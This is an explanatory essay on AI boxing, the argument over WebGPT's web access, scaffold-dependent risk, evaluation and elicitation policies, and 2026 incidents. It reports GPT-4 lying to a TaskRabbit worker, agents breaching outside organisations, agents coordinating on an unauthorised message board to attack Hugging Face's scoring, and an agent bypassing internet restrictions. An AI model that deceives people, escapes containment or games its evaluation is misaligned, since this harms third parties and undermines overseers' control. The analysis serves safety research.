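Some alignment researchers favored "boxing", or keeping AI systems cut off from the outside world. In *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI*, Hilton considered the concern that projects like WebGPT would encourage people to give AI more access to the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that more capable models need less access to cause harm, so only severe restrictions would help much, and those would hinder research. He preferred to discover problems while the stakes were still low, but he advised careful thought before training models on tasks that require real-world side effects.

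The argument continued in the comments on another of Hilton's posts, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* (August 2022), which listed WebGPT as part of OpenAI's alignment research. One commenter described WebGPT as roughly "reinforcement learning on the internet" and thought this was about the worst direction for AI in terms of immediate risks.

The critic did not think connecting GPT-3 to the internet was dangerous, but worried that other developers would do the same with stronger models. Those models would learn to win human approval where people could not easily supervise their actions and the effects could be permanent. The critic expected such training to make models more strategic and more likely to deceive people.

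Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher and one of the people who suggested the WebGPT project, defended it. He argued that a model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very likely be dangerous without it, because it would have better opportunities to cause trouble inside the company, for example by helping to develop later AI systems. Keeping a model offline would also make it less useful, he said, so developers would need a smarter one to do the same work, and he considered smarter models the main source of risk. He wanted developers to build an AI that "wouldn't stab you if your back was turned", and thought web access mattered little by comparison.

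Others in the discussion disputed that developers had to choose between a smart, boxed model and a less capable one with more access. They argued that a model could be excellent at a technical task but know little about how to manipulate people, and that restricting its access might help keep it that way. This argument is strongest for narrow tasks and weaker for tasks that require broad knowledge of the world, such as answering ELI5 questions.

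They also disagreed about what WebGPT's training would encourage. Christiano pointed out that the model was rewarded according to human judgements of its work, not for long-term effects on the internet that nobody could understand. The critic saw training for human approval as part of the problem. Nakano and colleagues' warning about cherry-picked references gives this view some support, since a model that cherry-picks can win approval by leaving things out. But selective quotation is much less serious than the strategic deception the critic feared.

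Their estimates of the risk differed by at least a factor of ten. Christiano put WebGPT's share of the risk from OpenAI's activities below 0.1%. The critic thought 1% was a more reasonable starting point, because the project used about 4–5% of the company's research staff. Part of the gap arose because Christiano counted only direct risk. He said his estimate would move closer to WebGPT's share of OpenAI's activities if he included indirect effects, such as helping the company raise money. He did not believe that publishing WebGPT had done more harm than good by attracting interest to the field, but he thought it was possible.

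Another commenter doubted that WebGPT had accelerated the field much, because Facebook had already published a dialogue system that used a search engine. The critic replied that Facebook's system seemed much more limited, since its model could not click links or browse between pages.

Christiano thought that if a successor to WebGPT were caught gaming its reward, researchers would learn a lot while doing almost no direct harm. The critic agreed that looking for risky behaviour early was generally reasonable, but wanted strong safeguards and a clear message that such research should soon stop.

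Hilton spent the first half of 2022 on a chat version of WebGPT. His colleague John Schulman then took over the project, which eventually became ChatGPT. OpenAI later used reinforcement learning on browsing tasks to train deep research. The critic was therefore right that WebGPT was close to commercial use and that developers would go further in this direction. But this doesn't show that WebGPT caused the later work, or that keeping models offline would have made them safer.

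Christiano believed that OpenAI would probably not have gone ahead with WebGPT if the arguments against it had been stronger. He was less confident about the company's other decisions and feared that it would take risks despite good arguments against them. A note added to *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* in March 2026 withdrew many of the post's claims about the company and warned that its leaders tended to make misleading statements.

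## Why does risk depend on the system and not only on the weights?

A language model can do harm only through people or programs that act on its output. The risk therefore depends partly on the tools, permissions and memory around the model, which anyone running it can change without retraining. The weights still limit what the model can do with that access. Evaluators tested GPT-4 inside an agent program before its release in March 2023, and European rules and developers' own policies now call for such tests. Scaffolds are harder to fit into laws that cover only models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.

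### From ability to harm

Tools, memory and permissions change what a model can do. For example, a model's command to delete a file has no effect if the program runs it from an account that can only read files.

The number of attempts can make a large difference. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

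A model that succeeds 2% of the time will nearly always fail a single test, but in 50 attempts it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter most when failures have few consequences and the user can recognise a success, and less if the first failure sets off an alarm. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a set of recommendations for AI companies, advises evaluators to allow many attempts where a real attacker would have them, as in coding, and often to give the model a web browser and a code interpreter.

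A model with the skill to shut down a factory's control system can do no damage without a connection to that system or a person who will follow its instructions. A complicated attack requires skill as well as access, but accidents require much less skill. For example, a weak model with permission to delete files can delete the wrong ones.

A safety test applies to the combination of model and scaffold that the evaluators tested. If they tested the bare model, the result may understate the risk of the same weights in an agent, and a scaffold written a year later can raise the risk again. A scaffold can also lower the risk. SayCan's robot could carry out only the skills on its list, and many agent programs ask a person to approve certain commands.

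Suppose someone asks a model to look for security weaknesses in a company's website. The user may be a criminal or a tester the company hired. The table compares three systems with identical weights.

| Setting | What the system can do | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Explain common weaknesses, using what the model learned in training | Find out which software the company uses and carry out every step |
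| Text and search | Also find recent security notices and public information about the company | Carry out every step |
| Code execution and network access | Also contact the website, read its response and try something else | Start the program, and stop it if something goes wrong |

A test in the first setting can measure how much the model knows about security, but not whether it recovers from an error message, because the model never receives one. In the last setting, mistakes also take effect directly, for instance if the program contacts the wrong company's website.

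A text-only model can still pose risks, because a person who follows its instructions gives it slow, limited access to the outside world. If the harmful part of a task is the information itself, adding a code interpreter may add little risk.

### GPT-4 inside an agent program

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, describes an early test of this kind. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, access to several early versions of GPT-4. ARC tested whether the model could gain resources and make copies of itself without human help.

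ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, write out its reasoning and pass work to copies of itself. ARC then tested whether this program, running on a cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included setting up an open-source language model on a new server and sending a deceptive message to a particular person.

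A system that can send messages may gain abilities from the people who answer them, so a list of its tools can understate what it can do. GPT-4 was ineffective at copying itself and gaining resources, but in one task it got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep automated programs out of a website. It messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people for small jobs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the solution.

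ARC's negative result came from an earlier version of GPT-4, which ARC could not fine-tune. The released version had a longer context and was better at solving problems. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement would require ARC to fine-tune and test the final model.

In another test, an outside expert gave GPT-4 tools for searching chemical literature, looking up molecules, planning their synthesis and checking whether a supplier sold them. The prompt used ReAct's pattern of thoughts, actions and observations. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found related compounds that were for sale. When the expert tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. The supplier's check is also part of the system that determines the risk, although neither the model's developer nor the scaffold's author controls it.

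OpenAI concluded that models are deployed "as part of complex systems" that include tools, people and institutions. It called for testing models in the context where they are used and for a margin of safety.

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four simple agents that combined language models with tools. The agents completed only the easiest of 12 tasks related to copying themselves and gaining resources. In one task, an agent researched a person online and drafted a personalised phishing email, but made several serious mistakes.

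An outside programmer soon built a similar agent on a laptop. According to *Reproducing ARC Evals' recent report on language model agents*, the agent could run system commands and use the Chrome browser. The programmer gave it access to accounts for renting servers and sending phone messages, but not to a debit card or an email address. Anyone with access to GPT-4 could have chosen different tools and accounts, and OpenAI could not have tested every combination before release.

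### A margin for later improvements

In March 2024, METR published an example protocol for testing how well models act on their own. To allow for scaffolds that nobody had built yet, METR (2024) suggested measuring a model's present ability, adding an estimate of what further work could bring out, and comparing the total with a limit set in advance. There could be separate limits for keeping the weights at all, using the model within the company, releasing it and training a larger version.

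The protocol sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person. Level 0 covers tasks of one to four minutes, and the tasks at each further level take four times as long. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level and adds up the seven averages to get *L*. The score in hours is

*H* = 4ᴸ / 60.

In one of METR's hypothetical examples, a model completes all of the shortest tasks, half of those that take one to four hours and a tenth of those that take four to 16 hours, which gives it a score of 1.7 hours. If a better scaffold raised its success rates by a total of 0.5 across the task-length levels, the score would double to 3.4 hours, because 4^0.5 is 2. The model would therefore pass a two-hour limit on its measured score but fail once a margin for better scaffolding was added.

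Choosing the size of the margin is the hard part. METR tried to estimate it in experiments where its agent work raised GPT-4's success rate by 8 points, though that gain was statistically uncertain. The right margin also depends on the decision. A company that publishes the weights has to allow for any fine-tuning that others might do.

METR gave one firm figure, which it called very conservative. For a model with a time horizon below one hour, it thought even training a successor with four times the computation was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. The strongest models are now above that threshold. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, though METR now calculates the horizon differently.

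A margin is of little use if the first measurement is careless. METR (2024) advises evaluators to give the model the best scaffold and tools available, then find out why it still fails. If a bug cut off the task instructions, or the model refused for ethical reasons that a little fine-tuning would remove, the evaluator should fix the problem or count the attempt as a success. If the model misunderstood a difficult technical idea, and honest efforts to fix this on separate practice tasks didn't help, the evaluator should count the attempt as a failure. Other cases are harder to classify, such as an agent that runs out of tokens because it checks its work too carefully, since a fix for one task may make others worse.

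Besides anticipating future scaffolds, active attempts to bring out a model's abilities make it harder for a developer to cheat by training the model to fail particular safety tests while keeping most of the underlying ability. METR wanted evaluators to declare that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's results dramatically, and suggested that another team then try to do so. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation in this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

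Davidson and colleagues argued for a similar buffer, because later techniques could bring out more ability than a test measures. They cited Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and a warning level as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. By the formula above, a model with a 10% success rate has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 independent attempts. The low pass mark therefore allows for repeated attempts as well as better scaffolds.

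### Scaffolds in codes and company policies

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the risk that the most capable models could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. The duties took effect in August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

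The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies to models, not to AI systems. Its recitals nevertheless state that companies should consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, other software that may surround the model and the computing power available when it runs. According to the recitals, these can change the model's effects, for example by making safeguards less effective.

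Companies must also run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they define in advance. Samwald and colleagues list training computation, user access, computation per answer and "affordances" as possible triggers. "Affordances" here means what a model is in a position to do, including its tools, and not SayCan's estimates of success. A company could therefore commit to retesting a model when it first gets network access, even if the weights haven't changed.

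For full evaluations, the code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the relevant appendix, which requires the effort to match what likely misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The listed methods include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning and more computation per answer. The code also calls for a safety margin to allow for incomplete elicitation and improvements after the assessment, which is close to METR's proposal.

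OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) calls for testing models with the best scaffolds available at the time, to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of them. If OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the tests may also need to include fine-tuning. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) describes adding suitable scaffolds so that the tests also reflect systems people are likely to build with the model.

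These provisions leave a lot to the company's judgement. The best scaffold available when a company runs a test may be surpassed a month later, and outsiders can seldom check how hard the company tried. "Reasonably foreseeable" is also a weak standard for a field in which AutoGPT appeared within weeks of GPT-4.

### Rules that count training computation

The AI Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and includes later fine-tuning in the count. Neither count changes when someone puts the finished model into a better scaffold.

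Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations, half of the European threshold, then spends another 1% on fine-tuning it to use tools, for a total of 5.05 × 10²⁴. If the tools improve its performance on some task as much as five times the training computation would have, the model performs that task like one trained with about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, though its actual total is still well below the threshold. The example exaggerates the problem if the gain applies only to arithmetic or trivia, since a larger training run usually improves many abilities at once.

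Many more people can also make such improvements. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computation used to train GPT-4, whereas fine-tuning for a new tool costs a tiny fraction of that. A regulator that watches purchases of AI chips could notice the large training run but would miss the later work. Davidson and colleagues recommend extending regulation to cover these improvements and how companies deploy models.

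Supporters of compute thresholds point out that a company can estimate training computation before the model exists, from the number of chips and the planned training time. A regulator therefore knows in advance which companies to supervise, which no benchmark score can provide. Computation is a rough guide to danger but a practical way to decide which models need closer testing.

It also makes sense to focus on the weights because every system built on a model shares them. A company that protects the weights from theft or withholds them affects all of those systems at once, while a rule about scaffolds would have to reach everyone who can write a short agent program. Comparisons of capable scaffolds also support this focus, since changing the model usually mattered more than changing the scaffold.

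The argument is strongest while the company keeps the weights on its own servers. The company can then monitor what users send and receive, limit how often they call the model and cut off a dangerous application. Davidson and colleagues thought such monitoring might reduce the need for a large safety margin. A company loses these controls once it publishes the weights.

Scaffold gains may also have a limit. METR tentatively concluded from its GPT-4 experiments that it is not easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent. If gains are small and predictable, a fixed margin can cover them. But METR still expected substantial room for improvement, and Davidson and colleagues left open whether the combined gains have a ceiling. Larger models often benefited more from these techniques, so a ceiling measured on one generation might be too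 low for the next. GPT-6 Astra gained more than 35 points on ARC-AGI-3 from a change in context management, so relying on METR's 8 points would be risky.

The replies justify using computation to decide whose models to examine, but not treating it as a measure of the danger. European law partly allows for this gap, since the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and the criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. A smaller model with a cheap scaffold could still escape notice until someone reported what the two could do together.

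### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, agents from two leading developers reached external computer systems during tests and training. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

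Earlier that month, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation had attacked the model-sharing website Hugging Face. OpenAI described its findings in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR examined the agents' behaviour separately in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

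In another case, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past its internet restrictions and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped the training run. WebGPT's developers had warned in 2021 that web access could be dangerous even during training, before any final safety test.

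The environment was necessary for each incident. An agent with no route to an outside system can't break into it, however capable its model is. This is clearest in Anthropic's case, where a correctly configured evaluation would have kept the models' work inside a practice environment. A model instructed to attack practice targets may also have little evidence that one of them belongs to a real company.

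But risk depends on more than access. In 2023, ARC gave GPT-4 a server, some money and the ability to run code, and it accomplished little. The models of 2026 could use an opening that GPT-4 probably could not have. This difference came at least partly from the weights, although the newer agents also had better scaffolds.

The models' behaviour matters most in the OpenAI cases. METR found that the Hugging Face attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring program worked, not at stealing the answers. The agents used means that OpenAI had not permitted. About 500 agents did not take part, so being in the evaluation was not enough to make an agent attack.

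OpenAI had meant to run separate agents, but the message board let them share information and coordinate, which gave them a form of memory and many more attempts at the same problem. An evaluator who had read only the planned list of tools and permissions would have assessed a different system from the one that was running.

Both the model and the environment therefore contributed, in proportions that differed between the incidents. The best way to separate the causes would be to repeat an incident with a different model or with the missing restriction in place, but nobody has published such an experiment. The accounts come largely from the developers, though METR's investigation provides some independent evidence about the Hugging Face attack.

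The companies responded by restricting what their models could access. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced that it was pausing other "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. OpenAI's pause depended on both the model and its tools, so less capable models could keep using tools and the most capable ones could still answer in plain text.
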